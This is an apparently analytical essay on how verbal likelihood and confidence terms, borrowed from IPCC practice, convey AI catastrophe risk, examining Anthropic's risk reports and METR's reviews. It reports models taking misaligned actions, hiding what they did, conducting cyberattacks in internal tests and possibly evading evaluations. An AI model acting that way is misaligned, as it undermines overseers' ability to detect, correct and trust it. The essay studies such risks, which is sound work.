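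The confidence scale has five levels: "very low", "low", "medium", "high" and "very high". To choose a level, authors judge the evidence (limited, medium or robust) and the agreement among experts (low, medium or high). Confidence rises with both, but there is no formula, so two teams could assign different levels to the same combination. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should say so and give no confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues add that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically".

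The evidence half of this scale is close to what Keynes called weight. Agreement is a less reliable guide when the experts have learned from each other. The guidance warns that groups tend to converge on a view and become too sure of it. It suggests that each member write down an estimate before the discussion starts.

The IPCC's 2013 report contains examples of both scales. It found that greenhouse gases likely caused between 0.5°C and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010, which means that the authors gave that range a probability of at least 66%. It also made three statements about how much the planet would warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled:

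- The warming is likely to be between 1.5°C and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

"Extremely unlikely" is an additional term for 0–5%. The third statement departs somewhat from the guidance, which calls for high or very high confidence when authors give an outcome a likelihood. It is still informative, because it puts the chance of extreme warming at 10% or less and indicates that this figure has weaker support than the others.

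### AI risk in the IPCC's words

Here is how Carlsmith's six credences look when translated into the likelihood scale.

| Premise, supposing the earlier ones | Credence | IPCC term |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | About as likely as not |
| Incentives | 80% | Likely |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | About as likely as not |
| High-impact failures | 65% | About as likely as not |
| Disempowerment | 40% | About as likely as not |
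| Catastrophe | 95% | Very likely |
| **All six** | **5%** | **Very unlikely** |

A reader who had only the six terms could multiply the ends of their ranges and find that the product lies between 0.7% and 19%. This range is much narrower than a ranking allows. But the words can still mislead anyone who combines them without doing the arithmetic, since six "likely" premises can lead to a "very unlikely" conclusion (0.66⁶ is about 8%).

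The terms at the bottom of the scale cause a bigger problem. "Very unlikely" describes the 5% that Carlsmith found alarming, though it sounds like a reason to stop worrying. "Exceptionally unlikely" covers both the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction by 2100 and Thorstad's 0.00002%, which a funder with a threshold of 0.25% should treat differently. Mastrandrea and colleagues recognise that improbable outcomes can matter a lot if they are large or irreversible, and encourage authors to give numbers for them where possible.

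On the confidence scale, a panel might report medium evidence and high agreement for premise A, that people will build superhuman AI, since even the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected something close to it by 2100. For premise B, that it will be hard to align, the panel might find limited evidence and low agreement, in which case IPCC authors would give no confidence level. They would also rate B separately from A, as their guidance directs whenever one finding depends on another.

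A panel on AI would have to be careful about what it leaves out. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) cites an analysis by Scott Janzwood, who found that IPCC authors had widely adopted the confidence scale. The paper adds that final reports mostly omit findings with very low confidence, for lack of evidence. The AI claims with the least evidence include those that would matter most if true. The IPCC's guidance does allow authors to include such claims, since it reserves "low" and "very low" confidence for areas of major concern and asks authors to explain why they have included those findings.

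### What readers think the words mean

The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed sentences from IPCC reports to 25 groups of people in 24 countries, in 17 languages, and asked what probability each sentence conveyed. One sentence said it was "very likely" that heat waves and heavy rain would continue to become more frequent. The IPCC defines "very likely" as over 90%, but only a small minority gave an answer in that range, and the vast majority put it at around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Readers generally gave answers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, as earlier American studies had also found.

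The researchers also tried printing the numerical range beside the word. For the most extreme terms, this doubled the share of answers that fitted the IPCC's definitions. In the American studies, the benefit did not depend on people's political or environmental views. But Verma, Howgego and Padma report that even with the range shown, only 40% of people gave answers that matched the definitions. Budescu told them that some people's own opinions about the climate may have influenced their answers, although the researchers had stressed that they weren't asking for those opinions.

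Small misreadings compound in a long argument. Suppose a panel calls each of three premises "very likely", given the earlier ones. The panel means at least 90% for each, so the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.9³, or 73%. A reader who takes each "very likely" as 70% gets 34% and decides that the conclusion is probably false.

Readers who take every likelihood term to mean a probability closer to 50% than intended will underestimate the probability of a climate danger that scientists call "very likely", and overestimate that of an AI catastrophe that a panel calls "very unlikely". The guidance also mentions evidence that readers interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are.

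At an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication, Budescu recommended letting authors print a narrower range than the default where the data justify it, such as "likely (65%–75%)". For AI risk, "very unlikely (2%–6%)" would keep the familiar term and still distinguish Carlsmith's estimate from Thorstad's.

Language models now answer many people's questions about risk, usually in words like these. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tested how a range of models interpret them. The models put the words in the same order as people do and mostly agreed with human readers, including about which words are ambiguous, but their interpretations varied between models and prompts. A model that interprets these words as people do may well repeat people's mistakes when it summarises a panel's report.

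### Acting on both scales

Suppose a panel reports with medium confidence that a catastrophe is very unlikely, meaning that its probability is at most 10%. It's not obvious how a government should use the confidence rating. Ignoring it would discard information, but the government would be mistaken to treat it as a reason to lower its estimate of the risk, because if the evidence for "at most 10%" is weak, the true probability could be higher as well as lower.

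In *Climate Change Assessments*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill look for a principled way to use both scales in a decision. Their approach relies on a trade-off between confidence and precision, because the same evidence can support a narrow range of probabilities with medium confidence and a wider one with high confidence. When more is at stake, the decision-maker should demand more confidence and therefore consider a wider range.

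In the earlier example, a restriction on AI is worth having if the risk is above 5%. A panel might put the risk at 1% to 3% with medium confidence, and at 0.2% to 10% with high confidence.

| Decision | Confidence required | Range to use | Choice of a cautious government |
|---|---|---|---|
| A one-month trial, with costs and benefits scaled down in proportion | Medium | 1% to 3% | Reject, since even 3% is below the threshold |
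| The full restriction | High | 0.2% to 10% | Accept, since 10% is above it |

"Cautious" here means choosing the option with the best worst case, as in Sahlin and Weirich's rule. The evidence is the same in both rows, and only the stakes differ. Many people reason this way, accepting a rough estimate when choosing a restaurant but not when choosing a surgeon.

The method is harder to apply to extinction. If no outcome could be more serious, a government should demand the highest level of confidence, and the range might then be so wide that the cautious rule would support almost any effective precaution. Someone also has to decide how much confidence a decision requires, which is partly a question of values that scientists can't answer for everybody. Readers can use the method only if the panel publishes several ranges for the same quantity.

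Helgeson, Bradley and Hill (2018), in *Combining probability with qualitative degree-of-certainty metrics in assessment*, proposed making the IPCC's language more systematic along these lines. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* objects that the IPCC could not apply their model coherently and that the results might mislead readers. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, defend the proposal against a critic who advised against adopting it. Researchers who have studied the confidence and likelihood scales closely therefore still disagree about how they fit together.

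### The international reports on AI

Two international bodies now review the evidence on AI for governments, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has a leading role in both. He chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, whose second edition Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) published in February with guidance from over 100 experts. Its introduction and its sections on future capabilities and loss of control use ordinary words and some percentages from forecasters, without defining a scale for likelihood or confidence.

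Bengio and colleagues call four scenarios for 2030 "plausible", ranging from AI progress stalling to AI matching or surpassing humans at cognitive tasks. A government can't tell from this which scenario to plan for first. Percentages are more helpful. Asked how likely AI was to soon make six years' worth of progress in two, AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20% and superforecasters 8%. The IPCC would call a 20% chance "unlikely" and an 8% chance "very unlikely".

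They describe loss of control as having "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity", and explain that experts disagree about it and that much of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In the IPCC's terms, this is probably limited evidence and low agreement. A careful reader can work out such a rating, but must repeat this for each risk to compare them.

Some claims have no qualifier, which the IPCC's guidance allows when the evidence is overwhelming. The executive summary states that current systems lack the capabilities to pose a risk of loss of control. But the same passage warns that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested, which could allow dangerous capabilities to go unnoticed before release. A confidence level would have shown how much the authors thought this weakened their claim.

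Bengio also co-chairs a scientific panel that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) has no defined scale either. It warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", which is consistent with any probability above zero.

The panel does list some areas where it "cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions", including the effects on jobs and the danger of engineered pandemics. Loss of control isn't on the list, but the panel calls these areas examples, so a reader can't conclude that the panel is confident about everything else.

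The report claims a "broad consensus" only for the document as a whole, and no member has to endorse every point. An IPCC author team would rate agreement on each finding, which would show whether the members are as united on loss of control as they are on, say, deepfakes. The UN panel could still adopt this practice in its first comprehensive report, due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026).

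## Anthropic's risk reports and their verbal ratings

Companies that build AI also rate its dangers in words. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published a series of reports on whether its own Claude models could contribute to a catastrophe. Each report bases its overall rating, such as "very low", on a list of claims, most of which have their own confidence word. The reports cover present models, not superhuman AI, but they address the questions behind premises B and C: whether a model has goals its makers didn't intend, and whether a model with such goals could do great harm.

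### The ratings so far

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) was the first in the series, and Bowman, Wagner and colleagues described it as practice for duties that Anthropic's safety policy might later impose. "Sabotage" here means that a model uses its access to an organisation's systems to tamper with those systems or the organisation's decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely.

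In the pilot, Anthropic (2025) rated this risk "very low, but not completely negligible". In February 2026, Anthropic published its *Sabotage Risk Report* on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and the first company-wide edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), which also covers other dangers. It added an assessment of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April and published a second company-wide report in August.

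| Published | Danger | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 | Very low, but not completely negligible |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| February 2026 | AI that automates research and development | Very low |
| February 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons | Very low (corrected to low in August) |
| April 2026 | Misaligned actions by Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
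| August 2026 | Misalignment in high-stakes settings | Low |

Adding "not negligible" to "very low" gives the rating a lower bound as well as an upper one, though both are vague. A chance of one in a billion is very low, but most people would also call it negligible.

In April, Anthropic added that the risk was "higher than for earlier models". It had seen Mythos Preview take misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks, and earlier versions of the model had in rare cases hidden what they were doing. Anthropic didn't think this made seriously harmful actions much more likely. Without the comparison, the April and February ratings would have looked the same. But the comparison doesn't show how much higher the risk is. If the earlier risk was 0.1%, then 0.11% and 0.9% are both higher.

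The Opus 4.6 report uses "very low" in its introduction, summary table and core argument, each time without a probability. The August report has a section of definitions, but the headline versions of its claims use only words. The detailed account in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also gives no figure for "low". The "eight-point scale" for the ratings reported by the website The Artifice is satire.

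The climate panel's scale would not help much in interpreting Anthropic's ratings. "Very unlikely" covers anything up to 10% on that scale, but a company that saw a 9% chance of its model contributing to a catastrophe would presumably not call the risk "very low". Anthropic's terms must refer to much smaller probabilities, though a reader can't tell whether the boundary between "very low" and "low" is closer to 1% or to one in 100,000.

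### The argument about Opus 4.6

The February report on Opus 4.6 has four main claims. The first three concern "dangerous coherent misaligned goals", meaning harmful goals that a model would pursue consistently across many situations.

- Claim 1: A model trained by Anthropic's current methods is "relatively unlikely" to have such goals.
- Claim 2: Anthropic's tests found no evidence of them in Opus 4.6.
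- Claim 3: Opus 4.6 is "very unlikely" to be capable of hiding them from those tests.
- Claim 4: The limits of its abilities make it very difficult for Opus 4.6 to do ambitious harm under Anthropic's security and monitoring.

Anthropic accepts that none of the first three claims is enough by itself, but concludes from all of them that the chance of such goals is "very low". Bayes's rule shows how the claims could together support that conclusion. The table gives the chance that a model has such goals after it passes the tests, assuming that a model without them always passes.

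| Chance of such goals before the tests | Chance that the tests would miss them | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 5.3% |
| 30% | 5% | 2.1% |
| 30% | 50% | 17.6% |

"Relatively unlikely" could mean 10% or 30%, so even if the tests rarely miss such goals, the probability after a clean result could be 0.6% or 2.1%. Claim 3 matters more, because if the tests had a 50% chance of missing such goals, a clean result would only roughly halve the original probability, and "very low" would be hard to defend.

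Anthropic bases claim 1 partly on a comparison with Opus 4.5, a similar model that people had used widely and in fairly high-stakes work without seeing warning signs. Anthropic's researchers had also tried to train misaligned models on purpose. Small changes to the normal training did not readily produce consistent bad goals, and the models that did misbehave mostly did so only in some settings. Anthropic notes that the comparison with Opus 4.5 would not work for every future model, because it requires an earlier model with similar training and abilities.

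Another reason is that the training tasks seemed too narrow to reward a model for seeking power. Anthropic had no precise definition of "narrow", so it asked Opus 4.5 to score every training task it could from 0 (no concern) to 100 (highly concerning). None scored above 18. The scores may be a useful check, but they are no more exact than words would be, because they are not probabilities and the instructions describe only the two ends of the scale. Anthropic also trained the model that gave the scores.

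Anthropic also admits that its case is "somewhat weaker" against context-dependent misalignment, where a model pursues a dangerous goal only in a narrow set of situations. Tests can only sample situations, so a clean result is less reassuring about a problem that might appear in one situation in a million. The company relies more on its safeguards against this kind of misalignment.

### Eight claims in August

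The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the argument about misalignment more finely. "Pervasive" misalignment, unlike the context-dependent kind, would affect a model's behaviour in general.

| Claim | What it is about | Anthropic's word |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| 2 | Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| 3 | Models have severe pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about | Very unlikely |
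| 4 | Expected harm from unknown, severe, context-dependent misalignment | Low |
| 5 | Safeguards would stop known or context-dependent misalignment from causing a catastrophe | Likely |
| 6 | Safeguards would stop unknown pervasive misalignment from causing a catastrophe | Somewhat likely |
| 7 | Anthropic's analysis of the possible threats is sufficient | None |
| 8 | Risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately | Low |

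Anthropic is less confident in claim 6 than in claim 5, which shows that the safeguards are weakest against a model that is thoroughly misaligned without anyone knowing. The company's case against that danger therefore depends heavily on claim 3, that such misalignment is very unlikely to exist. A critic with limited time should probably focus on claim 3.

The comparison doesn't show how much weaker the safeguards are against pervasive misalignment. If "likely" means 90% and "somewhat likely" means 60%, the safeguards fail four times as often against it (40% against 10%). If the words mean 70% and 65%, the difference hardly matters. The comparison also doesn't show how large the remaining danger is. "Very unlikely" could describe a 5% chance that pervasive misalignment exists or a 0.1% chance. With safeguards that fail 40% of the time, the chance of a catastrophe from it is 2% in the first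 case and 0.04% in the second.

Part of claim 5 makes a looser comparison, calling catastrophic harm from outside use of Anthropic's models "unlikely compared with internal usage". Read literally, this means that outside use is less likely than internal use to cause such harm, but not that either is unlikely to cause it.

Claim 3 has four supporting claims, each made with less confidence than Claim 3 itself. Experience with earlier models and the alignment assessment of the current ones each make unknown pervasive misalignment "unlikely". Experience with training processes designed to produce bad behaviour and an examination of how Anthropic trained these models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Four moderate reasons can together justify a stronger conclusion, but only if they are independent of each other.

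Suppose each "unlikely" reason would take someone from 50% to 15% by itself, and each "somewhat unlikely" reason from 50% to 30%. If all four are independent, their likelihood ratios multiply:

(0.15/0.85)² × (0.30/0.70)² = 0.0057

Someone who started at 50% would end at about 0.6%, which is a reasonable meaning for "very unlikely". If all the reasons rested on the same evidence, the person would stay at 15%. The right figure is probably in between. A test that misses a problem in this year's models may well have missed it in last year's, so experience with the earlier models would add less than it seems to. A reader needs to know how far the four reasons overlap to judge whether "very unlikely" is justified, and the confidence words don't include that information.

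"Unlikely" also describes a probability, while "low" describes expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A 1% chance of an event that kills 800 million people means 8 million expected deaths. Few people would call that low, though most would call a 1% chance unlikely. So readers can't rank the claims by confidence from the words alone. Claim 2 might involve frequent small harms and claim 3 a remote chance of an enormous one.

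Using the same word to rate each part of the risk and the total also causes a problem. Suppose "low" meant a chance of catastrophe below 1%, and known, context-dependent, pervasive and deliberately engineered misalignment each had a 0.9% chance of causing one. Each risk would be low, but the total could reach 3.6%, which would not be low. Anthropic's overall rating of "low" is therefore a stronger claim than a rating of "low" for each part, unless most of the parts are far below the boundary.

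Claim 7 is the only claim whose heading contains no word for likelihood or size, and the others depend on it. If Anthropic has missed some way in which a model could cause a catastrophe, the other seven claims could all be true and the overall rating could still be too low.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic published the August report on the 14th, covering the period up to 15 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026), the company attributed the higher rating for misalignment to recent cybersecurity incidents. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed cyberattacks by three of its models during internal tests. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low", but it raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. The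 Next Web reports that senior people in the company argued for and against the decision.

"Low" could mean at least three things here. The most straightforward is that Anthropic now thinks a catastrophe is more probable. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's formula shows that doubt about an argument can raise the estimated risk even if nobody finds a fault in the argument. Suppose the risk is 0.1% if Anthropic's argument is sound and 5% if it isn't. Someone who is 99% sure that the argument is sound should put the risk at 0.15%. If the incidents lower that confidence to 90%, the estimate rises to 0.59%, about four times as high, even though the risk if the argument is sound is still 0.1%.

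Anthropic may instead have kept the same best estimate but lost some trust in it, a change in what Keynes called the weight of evidence. In that case, the climate panel would keep the likelihood term and lower the confidence rating, giving something like "very low, with medium confidence". Or the company may have added a margin for caution, as an engineer might lower a bridge's stated load limit after finding rust that probably doesn't matter.

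Doubt about an argument and a margin for caution affect high risk ratings differently. If an argument puts a risk at 90%, and the risk would be 5% without it, new doubts about the argument should lower the estimate, but a margin for caution would never lower it. Anthropic has only had to rate small risks so far, where both raise the rating, so readers can't tell from its reports which of the two it was applying.

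So the change seems to mix likelihood with weight of evidence, or at least readers can't separate the two. If Anthropic returns the rating to "very low", its models may have become safer, or the company may have become more confident in an unchanged estimate. A government would want to treat these cases differently, because better evidence about a risk doesn't make the risk smaller.

The incidents were new evidence about how Anthropic's models behave and how well the company had understood them, so The Next Web draws too sharp a contrast between uncertainty and new evidence. Anthropic seems to have concluded that this evidence did not overturn any particular claim in its argument.

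Anthropic's correction to its February risk rating for chemical and biological weapons, from "very low" to "low", is easier to interpret. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that stop Claude from helping anyone make such weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything they had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

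Anthropic had assumed that a safeguard was working when it wasn't, so the risk in February was higher than the company thought. The reassuring search doesn't change that, because a risk can be high even if no harm follows. The discovery also affects how far to trust the other ratings, and Anthropic wrote that similar problems it doesn't know about now seem more likely. If the February rating had come with a confidence level, readers might have learned that it depended on safeguards nobody had fully checked, but only if Anthropic had been aware of that weakness.

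Comparing ratings over time also requires the thing being rated to stay the same. The February report's heading for its first danger is "Sabotage", and the August report's is "Misalignment in high-stakes settings". Anthropic also changed its threshold for treating a model as dangerous for the development of new weapons. The old test was whether AI could "significantly help" people trying to make them, and the new one is whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may give such people significant help but don't meet the new test. A reader who saw only that the models were below the threshold in both reports would not know that the threshold had changed.

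### METR's reviews

METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons, has reviewed several of these reports, beginning with the pilot. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6 but found some of the supporting claims weak. It thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, though it could have used more analysis in places.

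It is reasonable to agree with a conclusion while doubting some of its support if the argument has more support than it needs. In the example with four independent reasons, dropping one of the "somewhat unlikely" reasons raises the final probability from 0.6% to 1.3%, and dropping one of the "unlikely" ones raises it to 3.1%. Either result might still count as very unlikely. If an argument needs all its claims, as Carlsmith's does, a weak claim undermines the conclusion more.

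METR judged Anthropic's February case that the risk from automated research and development was very low more harshly. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR (2026) wrote that its reviewers "do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". The reviewers agreed with the conclusion in light of later evidence, but said they would probably have disagreed with it if they had only had Anthropic's evidence.

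These are separate judgements, one about the world and one about the argument, and a rating of "very low" conveys only the first. A reader who accepted the rating in February would have held a belief that METR later shared, but without good enough grounds at the time. If a company's safety decisions depend on such reports, the grounds matter as much as the result, because an unsupported "very low" might be wrong next time.

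Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, compared with the pace before AI began to speed it up, as an early warning that automated research may become dangerous. In August, it judged that its models had not yet reached this threshold but said it was "less confident" about this, SiliconANGLE reports. METR, which had access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other confidential data, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold by 15 July.

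Anthropic and METR may not disagree much. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the threshold has been crossed could honestly write either "not yet, but we are less confident" or "plausibly yes". But if Anthropic meant 10% and METR meant 60%, they disagree a good deal. If each had given a percentage, readers would know how far apart they are. METR's October estimate that progress had roughly doubled in speed doesn't settle this, because the range was wide and some of the acceleration had other causes.

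METR also reviewed the August argument about misalignment, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They questioned the report's methodology, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

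In its study of research speed, by contrast, METR had to leave out most of its best evidence because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping competitors. When evidence is redacted like this, outsiders have to decide whether to trust the reviewer because they can't judge the argument themselves.

Anthropic also had one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, review the draft section on misalignment. It gave the model access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked whether the section misrepresented or left out anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes, and Anthropic published it. It called the section candid and largely faithful, but described one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had entirely redacted one of the incidents most informative about alignment. Anthropic accepted these criticisms as fair. The review opened by acknowledging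 that a Claude model was assessing other Claude models, which is a good reason not to treat it as independent. But its criticisms of Anthropic are stronger evidence than its praise, because any bias would more likely favor Anthropic.

### Conceding a point without moving

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the August report. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he was wrong to be sceptical of the whole series, because Anthropic disclosed a lot that it could have kept quiet, some of it alarming. On balance the report made him somewhat more positive, provided that the company wasn't leaving out the worst. But he criticises Anthropic for conceding objections to its arguments without changing its conclusions.

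Conceding an objection without changing the conclusion can be legitimate. Anthropic may already have allowed for the problem when it chose the rating, in which case lowering its confidence again would count the same doubt twice. Or the objection may concern a claim that the argument doesn't need. But someone who responds to every objection this way should be able to name an objection that would have changed the rating.

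Coarse words make the habit hard to detect. Suppose "low" covers everything from 0.1% to 1%, and a series of objections leads Anthropic to quadruple its estimate from 0.2% to 0.8%. The published rating would still be "low", just as it would if the objections had changed nobody's estimate. Mowshowitz and other outsiders can't tell these two cases apart. Anthropic could easily address this by borrowing the device from its April report and adding "higher than in the last report" when it believes that.

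### Putting numbers on a safety case

Anthropic's lists of claims are a version of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Companies in older industries, such as nuclear power, have long had to write them. In a 2025 paper, Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to express confidence in AI safety cases with numbers instead of the verbal ratings Anthropic uses.

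They used a method called Assurance 2.0, in which the writer starts from a top claim and divides it into smaller ones until each can rest directly on evidence. The writer also looks for "defeaters", or reasons a step might be wrong, and must answer each one or accept the remaining doubt. Finally, the writer assigns a probability to each of the bottom claims and combines these into a confidence in the top one.

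The cyberattack example is an inability argument, which is based on what the AI system can't do. To make this kind of argument, evaluators usually list the ways an attacker might use the model, test it on simplified versions of those tasks, and infer from its failures that it couldn't help with a real attack. The inference can be wrong if the list is incomplete, if the simplified tasks are harder for the model than real attacks, or if the evaluators didn't bring out the model's full abilities.

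Barrett and colleagues found it hard to put numbers on their confidence, partly because test results alone don't give a probability. If a model fails 50 practice attacks out of 50, somebody still has to judge how likely it is that those were the right attacks to test, and there is no record of similar judgements to check this against. The numbers also have to be very precise. An expert may be able to distinguish 90% from 60%, but hardly anybody can tell 98% from the 99.3% that each of the example's seven components needs. With 98% for each, the product is only 87%.

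Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts in a Delphi process with language models to make the estimates easier to reproduce. Anyone can rerun a panel of models and read its reasoning, which is hard to do with a panel of people. But agreement among language models is weak evidence that a probability is right, for the reasons Kauk's survey showed.

Barrett and colleagues also found that trying to produce the numbers led to improvements in the safety case itself. They propose a way for developers to decide which defeaters to investigate first. Carlsmith's reviewers got a similar benefit from his six premises, since the step at which people disagreed was more informative than the total.

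### Adding up the doubts

There is a simpler way to combine confidence in several claims, which requires neither independence nor conditional probabilities. If a conclusion follows from a list of premises, it can be false only if at least one premise is false. The chance of that is at most the sum of the chances that each one is false. So the doubt about the conclusion can never be larger than all the doubts about the premises added together:

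P(conclusion is false) ≤ P(premise 1 is false) + … + P(premise n is false)

If five premises are each 95% likely to be true, the chance that at least one is false is at most 5 × 5% = 25%, so the conclusion is at least 75% likely. The 75% minimum applies when no two premises can be false together. If the premises are independent, two or more are sometimes false together, and the chance that all five are true is 77%. If they are always all true or all false, it is 95%.

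| Premises | Confidence in each | Lowest possible confidence in the conclusion | Chance that all premises are true if they are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 85% | 86% |
| 5 | 95% | 75% | 77% |
| 7 | 95% | 65% | 70% |
| 7 | 99% | 93% | 93% |
| 20 | 95% | 0% | 36% |

The bound works well for short arguments with strong premises. For Barrett and colleagues' seven components, guaranteeing 95% confidence overall means dividing five percentage points of doubt equally among them, which requires 99.29% confidence in each. The paper assumes independence, which gives 99.27%. The assumption therefore barely changes the confidence a developer needs in each component if it can't show that the failures would overlap.

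The bound is useless for long or doubtful arguments. Carlsmith's doubts about his six premises add up to 215%, so the bound only guarantees that the probability of his conclusion is at least zero. The bound is also only a minimum. If the premises of a safety argument guarantee at least a 75% chance that a system is safe, the chance that it is dangerous may still be lower than 25%, because the system may be safe for reasons that the argument leaves out.

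Anthropic could use the bound without publishing a probability for every claim. It could state the total doubt it allows and confirm that its doubts about the individual claims together stay within that total. For example, to keep the chance of a catastrophe from misalignment below 1%, the company could allow 0.2% for each of the four kinds in its August report and 0.2% for threats its analysis has missed, which Claim 7 covers. Reviewers like METR could then challenge a particular allowance, such as the one for missed threats, where 0.2% would be a bold figure for the chance of a catastrophe from something nobody at the company has thought of.
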